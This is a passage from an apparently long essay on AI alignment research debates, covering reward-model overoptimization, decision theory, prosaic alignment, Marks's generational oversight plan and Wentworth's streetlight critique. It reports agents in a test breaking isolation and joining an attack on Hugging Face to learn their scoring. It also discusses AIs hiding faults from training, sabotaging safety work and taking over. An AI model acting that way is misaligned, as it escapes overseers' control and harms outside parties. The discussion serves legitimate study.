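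Shai and colleagues could calculate the fractal before training anything. They then trained a small transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, to predict the next letter, looked for a linear map from its internal activity to the triangle, and found one that reproduced the fractal. This wasn't inevitable, since the network wasn't trained on the hidden states themselves. In another test, the network's activity also distinguished between beliefs that give the same prediction for the next letter but different predictions for later ones.

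A 2025 follow-up by Mateusz Piotrowski and colleagues shows more about how transfer works. An ideal predictor updates its beliefs one letter at a time. A transformer's attention mechanism can't do this directly because it looks at all the earlier letters in parallel, so the ideal theory gets some of the network's internal patterns wrong. When the researchers changed the equations to respect this limit, they could predict the patterns in detail. The theory did carry over to a trained network, but only after the researchers had studied the network and put its limits into the mathematics. They also used small networks trained on the output of artificial machines whose hidden states they already knew, whereas nobody can list the hidden states behind the text of the internet.

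In the August 2026 discussion, a commenter who considered computational mechanics and singular learning theory "real" progress said that nobody could yet put such work into practice in AI systems.

### Code-reading games and Newcomb's problem

FairBot's theorem is about programs that read each other's source code, and language models can write and read programs. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Swadesh Sistla and Max Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had models play games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma by submitting programs that could inspect the opponent's program. Some programs cooperated, some aimed only for the highest payoff, and some were deceptive.

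The theory of such games supplied the set-up and the vocabulary, and it had shown that cooperation was possible. It didn't predict how often models would cooperate or that some would try to deceive. Unlike FairBot, a language model doesn't require a proof before cooperating. It reads code quickly and informally, so it can miss a trick or be misled by a comment. The models' programs can be inspected, but nobody can read a network's weights and prove what it will do. The theorem could matter more directly if companies ever let AI systems make agreements through short programs that other programs can check.

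Decision theory has had a similar use. In Newcomb's problem, you can take a closed box alone or take both it and a clear box containing $1,000. A very reliable predictor has put $1 million in the closed box only if it predicted that you would take that box alone. Evidential decision theory treats your choice as evidence about what is in the closed box. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, taking only the closed box is worth $990,000 on average, and taking both is worth $11,000. Under causal decision theory, the contents are already fixed, so taking both boxes always gets you $1,000 more.

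Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) wrote a set of multiple-choice questions about problems like this. Some have a right answer, such as what a given theory recommends, and others ask which choice the model favours. Models varied a good deal in what they favoured, but those that were better at the reasoning tended towards evidential decision theory. Each model's attitude was also fairly consistent across question types.

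Yudkowsky had argued that an agent able to rewrite itself would abandon causal decision theory. The result doesn't show whether he was right, because the models were answering questions about hypothetical cases, not acting on a real opportunity to change their own reasoning. Their training text also includes decades of argument about Newcomb's problem, which may have shaped their answers. Although the theory's predictions remain untested, the researchers used it to decide what to ask, and it made a new kind of measurement possible. Two copies of the same model really are in a situation like Newcomb's, because each can treat its own choice as strong evidence about what the other will do.

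### Goodhart's law and reward models

The simplest theory has changed safety practice the most. An example is *Goodhart's law*, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure when people use it as a target. This is a serious concern for language models because developers often train them to score highly on a *reward model*, a second network trained to imitate human ratings.

In the simplest case, a reward model's score is an answer's quality plus an independent error, and both follow bell curves of the same width centred on zero. If an answer scores 4, you should expect about 2 of those points to come from quality and 2 from error, so high-scoring answers will usually be worse than their scores suggest. But answers that score 8 would still be better on average than answers that score 4, so in this case nobody would have a reason to stop optimising.

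Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton (2022) measured what happens instead, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Asking humans to rate everything would have cost too much, so they let one large reward model stand in for the humans and treated its scores as the truth. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, to imitate it, and then optimised answers against the smaller ones. The true score rose at first, levelled off and then fell, while the small model's score kept climbing. When they simply generated many answers and kept the best, the true score followed the curve

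$$R = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where $d$ measures how far the optimised answers have moved from the original model's, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. If $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.1, the true score peaks at 2.5 when $d$ is 5. By the time $d$ reaches 10, all the improvement has gone.

Gao and colleagues got this formula by fitting curves to data, not by deriving it from a theory of agents. In 2018, Scott Garrabrant, who also worked on logical induction, and Manheim had sorted the ways a measure can fail into four types, including bad luck in selection and the breakdown of a correlation at extreme values. Gao and colleagues used these types to discuss their results, so this piece of agent foundations gave engineers terms for what to look for, but no way to predict where the curve would turn down.

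Developers now routinely penalise a model for moving too far from where it started. They were already doing so in 2019, before these curves existed, because they had seen models produce nonsense that scored well. The curves made the danger easier to measure. This is also the only case here where researchers can tell an engineer roughly how much optimisation is too much, and they learned this by training the networks and watching the score fall.

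## Does aiming at AGI itself mean building it, studying today's models, or something else?

Critics of the agent puzzles often ask for more work aimed at the AGI problem itself, like Gao and colleagues' experiments, though none of the networks in those experiments was an AGI. These critics have meant different things by the request. Some want researchers to build an AGI and learn to make it safe along the way. Others want them to study the systems that companies are training now. A few would accept any work, including theorems and philosophy, as long as a finished AGI will need the result.

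### Building an AGI to learn how to make it safe

Shane Legg's 2008 comment already suggested building an AGI. If people can't solve Friendliness without a concrete AGI design, someone has to produce one. Ben Goertzel, who has led several AGI projects, turned this idea into a research programme in 2010. He agreed with the Singularity Institute that the ethics of AGI was a very important problem, but doubted that theory alone would solve it. He wanted researchers to build early, limited systems, such as artificial toddlers, video game characters and household robots. They would study how these systems think and behave, and develop a theory of safe AGI from the results.

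Many sciences began with practice, and theory came later. People used gunpowder for centuries before any chemist could explain it, and they learned much from the accidents. Yudkowsky worried that a failed AGI might leave nobody alive to learn from the failure.

He also thought Goertzel had the order wrong. In a 2008 book chapter he argued that researchers could not wait until they needed Friendliness to invent it, then add it to a finished design. One of his examples was neural networks, which researchers had spent decades making more powerful without asking whether anyone could read their decisions. He expected that making them readable afterwards would be hard. A team that left safety until later might find that it had chosen the wrong kind of machine.

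Later events count partly against Yudkowsky, because AI companies do add good behaviour to networks that are already capable, usually by training them on human ratings. This is called *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). Ngo says the early Bing chatbot known as Sydney did not have this training and produced "fairly unhinged" replies. So adding good behaviour afterwards works to some extent. But Yudkowsky was thinking of a system that could outwit the people judging it, and nobody has tried RLHF on such a system.

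Legg got the chance to do what he had recommended. Ngo, who joined DeepMind in 2018, recalls that Legg had recently founded two teams there, one working on AGI safety and the other on AGI itself. Some of Ngo's friends nicknamed the second the "danger team". It trained AIs to control characters in simulated worlds, and for a while it was developing a huge one called Gaia, where the characters would hunt and eat each other as animals did during evolution. Ngo doesn't think anything came of Gaia. The systems that became powerful were language models, which DeepMind's leaders had paid little attention to. Building an early AGI to learn about safety requires guessing what AGI will be like, as proving theorems about FairBot does, and the guess can be just as wrong.

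How much this matters depends on the race. In a discussion of the Institute's claims, one sceptic compared two products of probabilities:

$$P(W \mid F)\,P(G \mid W, F) \quad \text{and} \quad P(W \mid O)\,P(G \mid W, O)$$

$F$ means the careful people formalise Friendliness first, and $O$ means they take some other promising route. $W$ means they win the race to an AI powerful enough to protect humanity from later ones, and $G$ means the outcome is good. The sceptic thought that formalising Friendliness first would make winning many orders of magnitude less likely, and that a win by the other route would still lead to a good outcome more than 1% of the time.

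Suppose the formal route has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing AGI first, and a 90% chance of ending well if it does. Its total chance of success is then 0.009%. If the other route has a 1 in 20 chance of being first but only a 2% chance of then ending well, its total is 0.1%, about eleven times as high. With these odds of being first, the formal route is the better bet only if an AGI built without a formal theory would almost never turn out well. If its chance of turning out well were 1 in 10,000 instead of 2%, for example, the other route's total would fall to 0.0005%. The Institute believed roughly this, but the sceptic complained that it had never argued for it convincingly.

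However, both products count only the cases in which the careful people win. The most important thing the formula omits turned out to be the effect of their entry on everyone else. If it makes the others hurry, it also worsens the odds in all the cases where the careful people lose.

### MIRI's own plan to build one

MIRI also meant to build an AGI. In *How does MIRI Know it Has a Medium Probability of Success?*, a reply on the organisation's behalf says that success most obviously means "actually constructing" a friendly AI, and that it would be very dangerous for MIRI to organise itself around anything else. MIRI and Goertzel agreed that the people who cared about safety should build AGI, but disagreed about how much theory had to come first.

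Carl Shulman, a researcher, wanted the team to be small because a small team could hold itself to very high standards of proof, know its own limits, and "actually stop and abandon" a design that it couldn't show to be safe. Wei Dai answered in *Outside View(s) and MIRI's FAI Endgame* that such a team could probably never meet its own standards. Philosophers have made progress on many questions, but they have almost never agreed that an idea is the last word on a significant problem, and a friendly AI would depend on several new philosophical ideas at once. If everyone can foresee that the team will have to abandon its design, it has little reason to start.

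Shulman's safeguard also has a drawback, because the more willing a careful team is to stop, the more likely a less careful team is to finish first.

Wei Dai returned to the subject in 2026, after Ngo praised the intellectual clarity of the early rationalists, the community around Yudkowsky. Wei Dai pointed out that their ideas included a plan to build a self-improving AGI with a small team and possibly only one philosopher. He believed that MIRI still had some such plan in 2016, though others in the discussion doubted this. Ngo replied that the plan at least failed gracefully, because its first step was to solve agent foundations, not to spend a lot of money and computing power on systems that nobody understood. MIRI never built anything dangerous, but it never had a working design either, so nobody knows whether it would have given one up.

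### Studying the systems that companies train

In 2016 Paul Christiano suggested a way to work on real systems without joining the race to build AGI. He asked researchers to suppose that AGI will be *prosaic*, meaning that people will build it in a way "which doesn't reveal any fundamentally new ideas about the nature of intelligence", as Ngo quotes him. If so, the ingredients of AGI already exist, and researchers can start looking for ways to align systems made from them without waiting for someone to build AGI.

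Christiano was answering two groups. One held that nobody can do useful safety work without knowing more about what powerful AI will look like. The other, which included several people at MIRI, held that prosaic AGI probably can't be aligned and that the only hope is to understand intelligence much more deeply first. Ngo notes that people in both groups could use their view to justify building an AGI themselves, the first to have something to study and the second to have something better than a neural network.

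Christiano's supposition has proved very accurate as a forecast. Ngo, who is otherwise critical of him, writes that we are now much closer to AGI without having learned anything fundamentally new about intelligence. He also credits Christiano with predicting, contrary to Yudkowsky, that progress would be gradual.

The record of the alignment methods is less impressive. Around 2018, researchers were discussing three proposals for supervising AIs on tasks that people can't easily judge:

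- *Iterated amplification*, which was Christiano's own, combines many AIs that imitate a human. If each imitation is safe, the hope is that the whole team will be safe as well as more capable.
- In *debate*, Geoffrey Irving's proposal, two AIs argue against each other and a human decides who won.
- Jan Leike's *recursive reward modelling* uses AIs to help people evaluate the next AI's work.

This field is called *scalable oversight*, which Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes as the problem of aligning models smarter than humans. Ngo agrees with Yudkowsky that in iterated amplification, the hard part of the problem is hidden in how the imitators interact. Imitators that are each harmless can still do harm together. Ngo also points out that the three men and their colleagues mostly worked on something simpler, RLHF, which they regarded as a first step, and that "to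 a first approximation" they never took the next one.

In his reply to Ngo, Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's scalable oversight team, defended the simple step of trying human ratings alone first. He argued that if researchers had gone straight to debate and it had seemed to work, the benefit might have come entirely from the human ratings that debate also uses. Nobody could tell without first measuring how well ratings work alone. Marks added that practical applications help researchers separate real insights from illusory ones.

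Ngo answered that asking whether a method works gives researchers very little information. He would rather they look for surprising behaviour and try to explain it, which he compared to Darwin's fascination with beetles that other people found ordinary. One of his examples is *grokking*, in which a network that seems only to have memorised its training examples suddenly picks up the general rule. Both men want people to study real networks, but Marks's researcher would learn whether a particular safeguard helps, while Ngo's might learn something that still holds when the networks have changed.

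### Are today's models AGI, or another stand-in for it?

In Anthropic's first paper, published in 2021, its researchers claimed that their kind of research faces the alignment problem directly. In a passage Ngo quotes, they wrote that if people can address a problem directly, "one needs a good excuse for not doing so". They thought alignment researchers had a good excuse when there was no general and highly capable AI to study, but lost it once there were large language models.

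If today's models were AGI, studying them would be studying AGI itself, but people disagree about whether any of them qualifies. Ngo wrote in August 2026 as if none did, and noted that Dario Amodei and Jan Leike had expected AGI to exist by then. Marks gives a partial explanation, which is that AI helps less with tasks whose results people can't easily check, such as investigating an incident and writing an accurate report, than with tasks whose results they can. Marks thinks it still helps more with the hard-to-check tasks than it might have.

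Amodei described a more modest aim to the journalist Karen Hao. Since nobody knew what AGI would look like, he said, he and his colleagues looked for "things that aren't AGI" but that present some of the same difficulties. Today's models then stand in for AGI, as a mouse stands in for a patient. How well a stand-in works depends on the question, since a mouse can be excellent for testing whether a drug damages the liver but poor for testing whether it relieves grief.

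By 2026, researchers could use existing models to study several of the old worries. In July, agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. They seemed to be mainly trying to find out how the test would score them. Researchers can now examine a running system and its logs to study something close to Soares and Fallenstein's worry about reward signals, without assuming that the agents maximise anything.

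People originally worried most about AI that could take over, and Marks himself says that today's AIs don't take over because they can't. Every experiment so far has therefore shown how a model behaves when it would lose a serious fight with its developers. An AI that behaves well because it wants to may give exactly the same results as one that behaves well because it has no alternative. Relatedly, Ngo says that people should treat "safe" as a different property in past, current and future systems.

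So the language model is also a stand-in for AGI, though its faults are very different from FairBot's. Unlike FairBot, it is produced by the kind of training that will probably produce an AGI. But the shutdown problem at least describes an agent that can disable its shutdown button. Someone who wants to know what RLHF does to a network should clearly experiment on a network. To predict what an AI would do once nobody could stop it, a current model may be no more useful than a three-step calculation, and it is much harder to analyse.

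### Working on whatever a finished AGI will need

Ngo thinks that Christiano and MIRI both overlooked the possibility that companies could build AGI out of ordinary neural networks and other people could use a deeper understanding of intelligence to align it. They treated that understanding as needed mainly to build an aligned AGI from scratch. Ngo now supports agent foundations because of this possibility. He blames part of the oversight on the phrase "prosaic AI alignment". Christiano seems to have meant the alignment of prosaic AI, but readers could easily take it to mean prosaic methods of alignment.

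If an AGI made of neural networks can't be aligned without a theorem about agents of the kind Ngo proposes, then the theorem is part of the AGI problem, even if it bears little resemblance to an AGI. Research on how steel weakens in the cold is work on ships in the same way. Ngo's proposal doesn't fit the other two interpretations of aiming at AGI, because he doesn't want alignment researchers to build an AGI, and a theorem about agents isn't a study of today's models.

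Nobody has built an AGI, so nobody can list what it will need. It is unclear, for example, whether the list should include a solution to decision theory. Wei Dai recalls that the early Singularity Institute wanted decision theory solved before anyone built an AGI, partly because an AGI with the wrong theory might give in to threats or fail to cooperate with other AIs. Whether designers have to prevent these serious failures depends on whether the AGI could work out a better theory before it met any threats, and people who agree about everything in decision theory can disagree about that.

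When people are this uncertain about what an AGI will need, they can defend almost any research as something it might need. The usual remedy is to reason backwards from a safe AGI to its requirements, but this works only as well as people can reason about a machine they have never seen. Marks criticises Ngo for trusting his own ability to recognise progress too much, in a field with few other ways to check it. Ngo replied that he had come to agent foundations from very different work, and that other scientists often take decades to recognise a breakthrough. That is true of some breakthroughs, but people who have spent decades on a dead end can make the same argument.

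### Research that hastens AGI

Work that a safe AGI needs may also help an unfriendly one, which is why Wei Dai had mostly given up decision theory by 2011. He thought the only safe topics left in the field were ethics and the study of how philosophy makes progress, and that money could do little to speed up either.

Research can be harmful in this way even if it helps friendly AI far more than unfriendly AI. Someone in these discussions imagined that decision theory multiplies the chance of a friendly AI by 10 and the chance of an unfriendly one by only 1.1. If the chances start at 0.1% and 50%, they become 1% and 55%, so the work adds 0.9 percentage points to the chance of the good outcome and 5 to the chance of the bad one.

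Wei Dai wanted to pause the research until people could run copies of human brains on computers (brain emulation) or make humans more intelligent. He hoped these cleverer minds would have a better chance of getting friendly AI right. One critic answered that decision theory can't be separated from the rest of the theory of Friendliness, so if everyone stopped, unfriendly AI would come first by default. Another put the chance that nobody would ever solve Friendliness at about 95% if people worked on it before brain emulation arrived, and 97% if they waited. If those guesses are right, pausing raises the chance of failure by only two percentage points, and whether to pause depends on how much the research speeds up unfriendly AI.

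Fifteen years later, research on the agent puzzles doesn't seem to have sped up AGI much. The AI companies built today's models by training larger networks, with no obvious help from decision theory. According to Ngo, the research that did speed up AGI was the kind that critics of the puzzles had asked for.

In his August 2026 account, Ngo describes *pragmatic alignment*, a way of thinking in which people justify their work by its expected effect on how AGI turns out, and almost never object in public when others misuse the same kind of argument. He believes this way of thinking helped the three leading AI companies push towards AGI in the name of safety.

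At OpenAI, Amodei argued for larger language models partly because people would need a strong model before they could have a meaningful conversation with it about human values. He then led the effort to train GPT-3 on 10,000 processors. Another OpenAI project, WebGPT, let a model look things up on the internet, and one argument for it was that this would make the model more honest. A researcher later described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web". Irving moved from OpenAI to DeepMind, where he helped start the company's first large language model and then led work on Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF. DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, had expected RLHF to fail because it was too easy, but said afterwards that "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot". At Anthropic, the researchers who wanted to tackle alignment directly had to build an assistant before they could make it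 helpful, honest and harmless, and that assistant was the predecessor of Claude.

OpenAI's own figures suggest how much the alignment work was worth commercially. Raters preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with RLHF to those from a version of GPT-3 about 135 times as large. The comparison probably overstates the benefit of RLHF, since the small model had been trained to please the same raters. Christiano has argued that ChatGPT would have had much the same effect if OpenAI had trained it on examples of good conversations instead of using RLHF. That can't be tested, but Hassabis's remark and the raters' preferences both suggest that RLHF made chatbots useful sooner.

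Some people defended the acceleration itself, arguing that it is safer to use up the easy improvements early. They worried about an *overhang*, a stock of unused resources that lets AI improve very suddenly once somebody uses them. If researchers hold back for ten years while computer chips get better, the first company to start will advance too fast for anyone to keep up. Christiano argued that avoiding RLHF would create such an overhang, because people would underestimate AI for longer and then rush to invest.

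Ngo replies that each person who argues like this assumes that something else will limit progress. One researcher improves algorithms because chips are scarce anyway, while another helps increase the supply of chips because algorithms are the real obstacle. Each argument is reasonable if the other person doesn't act on theirs, but if both do, nothing is left to limit progress. Marks, who disagrees with Ngo about much else, also thinks the overhang arguments look bad or half-baked in retrospect.

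A commenter under Ngo's article gave a simpler reason to doubt the value of commercially useful safety work. Companies will eventually solve any problem that stops them selling a product. If researchers solve it a year early, companies reach dangerous systems a year earlier, and everyone has a year less to think about the problems that don't affect sales. Someone replied that this argument conflates problems obvious enough for a company to want to fix with problems so obvious that the whole world will wait for a fix. If the company would have released the system anyway, an early solution is a gain.

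Researchers can also keep quiet about ideas that would speed up AI. Jan Kulveit, whose research group in Prague studies complex systems and alignment, recalls that in early 2023 its members discussed giving language models a space to think in, like a whiteboard, and decided not to write the idea up. Models that reason at length before answering are now standard, so the group's silence can't have delayed them by much. One participant thought that having an idea is a small part of making it succeed. If so, publishing a proposal does less harm than building the system it describes, and decision theory is among the less dangerous things to publish.

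Ngo's history has limits as evidence. He worked at DeepMind and OpenAI and saw part of it himself, but he relies on memory for much of the rest, and he has withdrawn one of his claims about Amodei. Christiano told him that he had not supported scaling up GPT-2. Ngo also says he isn't confident that faster progress has been bad for the world, because he doesn't think anyone can reliably predict consequences on that scale. He is confident, more narrowly, that people who set out to advance safety ahead of capability did the opposite, and that nobody should trust the reasoning that led them there.

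### Does each generation only need to be safe enough to align the next?

Marks partly agreed. As he read about Christiano's decisions, he kept thinking he would have made the same ones, so if they made things worse, he should change course. But he also wanted the benefits counted. Today's models could have been just as capable but done far more damage. They could have reasoned in a form nobody can read, instead of producing text that roughly follows their thinking. They could have been useless for the kind of hard-to-check work that safety research involves. Marks thinks alignment research deserves part of the credit for avoiding each of these outcomes, while Ngo thinks people mostly got lucky.

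Marks then set out a plan that doesn't require anyone to solve alignment for a superintelligence in advance. Call the successive generations of AI systems AI-1, AI-2 and so on. For each generation $N$, two things have to be true:

1. AI-$N$ does not successfully take over.
2. AI-$N$ helps people enough to make both of these things true of AI-$(N+1)$. It has to be capable of the work, and it must not sabotage it.

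In April 2026, Anthropic asked whether language models, which already help people develop their successors, could give alignment researchers the same kind of help. Marks's plan depends on the answer being yes. Under that plan, small improvements also matter a good deal, because a model slightly less inclined to sabotage safety work makes every later generation slightly safer.

The plan has the same structure as the tiling problem, but MIRI's agents needed a proof at every step, whereas Marks's developers would rely on tests, monitoring and the judgement of earlier models. Löb's theorem therefore doesn't block them, but they have to accept some risk at each step. If each of twenty generations had an independent 2% chance of taking over, the chance that none of them did would be about 67%. The steps probably aren't independent, because a good generation might find faults in the next one that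 people would have missed, and a bad generation might pass on its own faults.

Ngo objected that the first condition gives developers no feedback. A company can observe that its AI hasn't taken over, but not how close it is to doing so, so the company can go on believing that the plan is working until it fails. He compared the developers to a British governor of India, vastly outnumbered and in control only because the people he governed were divided. The governor's reports would look much the same whether he was secure or a year from losing control. Copies of one AI model, trained to have the same character, may also act together more easily than the people of India did.

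Ngo suggested testing instead whether an AI gains more power for itself than people gain by using it. That could in principle give a warning before a takeover, because power can shift gradually. He admitted that it is hard to say what counts as an AI having control, and he did not show that Anthropic's systems would fail the test. He guessed that Anthropic has no compelling reason to believe that Claude hasn't already subverted part of the company's computers, but offered no evidence that it has.

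Incidents like the one at Hugging Face give developers some feedback about what their agents will try, but only about attempts that somebody noticed. If developers respond by training the next generation until such incidents stop, the number of incidents will fall whether the agents become safer or just get better at hiding.

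## Why do researchers drift towards tractable but peripheral problems?

People who want to find out what an AI would do if nobody could stop it may settle for counting incidents, because that is much easier. This is an example of the *streetlight effect*. *Streetlight Effects* (Khurana, 2023) describes it as a bias that arises because people tend to search where it is easier to look. The name comes from a joke about a drunk man who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because the light is better there.

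Each side in this dispute suspects the other of drifting towards tractable but peripheral problems. Critics think theorists study formal agents because it is possible to prove things about them, and some theorists think experimenters study chatbots because they are readily available.

### Wentworth's postmortem

In December 2024 John Wentworth, who hopes to find a theory that predicts what agents do, accused most alignment researchers of working on problems because they are easy, and not because humanity's survival might depend on them. In *The Field of AI Alignment* (Wentworth, 2024), he takes this as given, links to other articles for the arguments, and tries to explain how it happened.

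His main explanation is selection. He imagines two newcomers, Alice and Bob. Alice works on *eliciting latent knowledge*, the problem of getting an AI to report what it knows when its users can't check. For example, an AI that guards a diamond might know that a thief has taped a photograph over the camera, while the owners still see a diamond on their screen. Bob works on debate, which Geoffrey Irving proposed. After a few months, Alice understands why her problem is hard, realises that she is getting nowhere, and moves to AI governance. Bob has some small results, so he carries on and funders keep paying him. They can easily see that he is making progress on something but can't easily measure whether it helps humanity survive.

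Suppose 100 people enter the field, half choosing hard problems and half choosing easy ones. If 80% of those working on hard problems give up each year, but only 20% of those working on easy ones do, then after two years 2 people are left on hard problems and 32 on easy ones. About 94% of the remaining researchers now work on easy problems, though nobody has changed their mind about which kind matters more. Wentworth grants that under this model the easy problems could still be the right ones to work on.

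He thinks selection also acts on theories of safety. In his example, a chief executive called Sam wants to win the race to AGI but needs a safety strategy, so he consults two experts. Eliezer's view of alignment rules out racing. Paul's view, read loosely, might sometimes allow it, and a distorted version of it becomes company policy. (The names plainly allude to Sam Altman of OpenAI, Yudkowsky and Christiano.) The company adopts the same theory whether Sam is cynical or fooling himself.

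Selection takes time, so it can't explain why newcomers drift towards easy problems almost at once. Wentworth explains this with a second model, which he calls "flinching away". Carol, another newcomer, notices that if an AI tampers with its sensors, people can't see that anything went wrong, so they can't learn from the mistake or train the AI not to repeat it. She briefly wonders how anyone could manage without trusting the sensors at all, but she sees nowhere to begin and turns back to something easier within seconds. If she justifies this at all, she does so afterwards. She may add an assumption that removes the difficulty, or say that her work is meant for near-term AIs, which can then solve the harder problem themselves. Wentworth thinks that most often she doesn't consider the matter, because her friends treat her work as useful.

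The selection model is more convincing. It can explain the drift even if everyone is honest and clear-headed, and researchers could test it by counting who leaves the field and what they were working on, though Wentworth offers no such count. The flinching model is much harder to test. Wentworth says that a person who has flinched will always find a rationalisation, and will soon find another if someone argues her out of the first. On that view, any defence a researcher gives of her work can count as a symptom. But one of his examples of a rationalisation, that near-term AIs will help with the harder problem, is close to the plan that Sam Marks defends at length. Marks may be wrong, but his reasons could be good even if he would have liked the conclusion anyway.

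### Researchers who reject the charge

Wentworth said he wouldn't argue with the researchers he was criticising and apologised to them for that, but several people still argued with him.

One reader doubted that researchers avoid the hard problems, since the field rewards people who find a new difficulty or a new argument that a problem is hard. Someone replied that five years earlier people had more or less openly said that the real problems were too difficult, that they had to eat and have friends, and that they would look for funding for something vaguely related. Another participant had met 100 to 200 people who work mainly on AI safety, and thought the vast majority were doing something comfortable. The first reader said that about 90% of the alignment researchers they knew were doing work that looked like a good approach to the main problem. They named several organisations, including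 METR and the Alignment Research Center. The Alignment Research Center had posed the latent-knowledge problem, which Wentworth uses as his example of a hard one. These impressions depend heavily on whom each person knows.

The doubter also proposed a test: if these projects are useless, Wentworth should be able to convince the people working on them. The doubter was fairly sure he couldn't. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a co-author of "Logical Induction", answered that attachment to an idea can distort how someone judges a whole range of arguments. A person who hopes to keep an AI safely inside a sealed computer may refuse to believe that an AI could become vastly more capable than humans. That disbelief then makes it look safe to release AIs in stages and recall any that misbehave. Such attachment could explain why researchers remain unconvinced, but another possible explanation is that Wentworth's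 arguments aren't good enough.

A reviewer later made a simpler objection to the article, that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is just sensible attention to what people can solve. The joke about the drunk is unfair here because he knows his keys are in the park. Suppose instead he thinks there is a 10% chance he dropped them under the streetlight and a 90% chance he dropped them in the park. An hour's search under the light has a 90% chance of finding them if they are there, so its overall chance of success is 9%. An hour's search in the dark park has only a 5% chance of finding them if they are there, so its overall chance is 4.5%. He should therefore start under the light, even though the keys are probably in the park.

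After an hour without success, though, the chance that the keys are under the light has dropped to about 1%. An hour in the park now has an almost 5% chance of success, so he should move. Researchers have more trouble noticing when to move, because they nearly always find something. Bob was looking for a way to align AI and found a small result about debate. If he counts that as success, he will never have a reason to try harder, more central problems.

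Leo Gao, who measured what happens when developers optimise too hard against a reward model, pointed out that most work in many fields is poor, partly because of bad incentives, but a few people do good work anyway. So a high proportion of useless papers doesn't show that alignment is in unusual trouble. It would be more worrying if the few people working on the hard problems couldn't keep their jobs, as happens to Alice.

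Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel had more reason than most to welcome the article, because he had helped to organise ILIAD, a theory conference that Wentworth praises for attracting people who can see ways into the hard problems. He shared some of Wentworth's concerns, but thought blanket dismissal of mainstream work was silly and would antagonise the people theorists need to persuade. He was excited by sparse autoencoders, which pick out interpretable patterns in a network's activity, and thought research on debate was vitally important. He also expected frightening demonstrations of what AIs can do to influence policy more than a long conceptual essay would, though these may not be deep science.

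Gietelink Oldenziel believes mathematical research on alignment is neglected and may be crucial. But he also said that it may come too late or fail to deliver what it promises, while methods for today's systems succeed. If theory does succeed, he expects it to do so by engaging with "pretty mundane, prosaic things". Benson-Tilsen remained frustrated. He thinks any attempt at alignment will fail if it doesn't deal with certain specific problems, and that most newcomers carry on as before after hearing these problems explained. When Gietelink Oldenziel asked why he was so confident about these problems, Benson-Tilsen said he was more confident that most people in the field didn't understand them.

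### Theorists have a streetlight too

Wentworth's selection model applies equally well to the agent puzzles. A theorem is a tangible result, and a mathematician can check it without knowing whether it will make any AGI safer. Soares and Fallenstein had reasons for choosing tractable problems in 2014, but that doesn't exempt them from the model, because Bob has reasons for his choice too.

Enjoyment can have the same effect as funding. In August 2026, Vladimir Slepnev called agent foundations "extremely fun" but barely connected with today's AIs, and added that he just loves doing it and is somewhat averse to overselling it. In the same discussion, a commenter who was apparently also Slepnev recalled joining the Singularity Institute as a research associate to do mathematics about decision theory. He found less of the mathematics he liked than he had hoped, and received so many emails about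 saving the world that he couldn't keep up. He left later that year.

Good mathematicians usually enjoy mathematics, and their enjoyment doesn't make it irrelevant. But a field that attracts people with its puzzles will tend to keep those who would go on solving them even if the solutions didn't help. Another discussion, in 2023, raised this worry about people who become absorbed in puzzles of agency with no link to risk from AI. A researcher could get there by sensible steps, first wondering whether an AI can trust its successor, then learning about Löb's theorem, and then coming across an open question about proof systems. She doesn't have to be avoiding anything to end up there, because the open question is interesting.

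Chris Leong worried in 2019 that researchers who adopt a mathematical model too early can settle a question before they have thought about it. In the usual calculation for Newcomb's problem, for instance, the predictor is right 99% of the time. Anyone who accepts that number can compare decision theories without asking how the predictor knows, or whether it would be equally reliable about someone who reasons in an unusual way. Those may be the questions that matter when the agent is a real machine.

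Benson-Tilsen is harsh about most experimental work, but he criticises theory too. He compares alignment researchers to ancient Greeks who want to reach the Moon. Most leading alignment research, he says, is like drawing nicer sketches of the Moon as seen with the naked eye, and most agent foundations work is like mathematicians playing around. The mathematicians would eventually get to calculus, which a Moon flight needs, but only after a very long time.

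Wentworth's remedy doesn't protect theorists from the effect either. He blames the field's drift mainly on recruitment through student clubs of the effective altruism movement, which bring in fairly typical science students. He would rather recruit people with roughly the skills of a physicist a few years past a doctorate and have them work in a mostly separate community, because in his experience physicists who understand the hard problems see at once where to start. But Bob could see where to start too, and a physicist knows more ways to calculate than a student does, so she will find more problems she can make progress on, including ones that don't matter. In a separate community, she would also meet fewer people likely to tell her that a problem doesn't matter. The reviewer who defended tractability thought that most of the article amounted to a person with a taste for physics-like approaches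 complaining about everyone else's taste.

Adam Shai, whose team found the predicted fractals inside small transformers, also disagrees with much of the mainstream. But in a comment that Gietelink Oldenziel passed on, he said that people who reject the mainstream approach have to show that theirs is better or do the work better themselves. Trying an idea on a concrete model or experiment helps to convince others and is one of the main ways to find out that you have been fooling yourself. He warned against becoming an "outsider who makes no real progress even if they talk about cool stuff".

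### What happened to the neglected genes

Alignment researchers can't easily settle these accusations, because nobody yet knows which problems will matter. Geneticists are better placed, because they have independent signs of which of the more than 19,000 human protein-coding genes matter to health.

In *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored* (2018), Stoeger, Gerlach and colleagues used 430 physical, chemical and biological features of 12,948 human genes to predict how many papers scientists had published on each. They fitted a model to 90% of the genes, predicted the rest, and repeated this with at least 400 random splits. The predicted ranking of genes had a correlation of 0.64 with the real one, where 1 would be perfect. Using only fifteen of the features gave a correlation of 0.61. These included the length of the gene and how much of its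 product various tissues contain, which researchers had long suspected of making a gene easier or harder to study with traditional methods. When Stoeger and colleagues added the number of papers on the matching genes in animals and other laboratory organisms, the correlation rose to 0.87.

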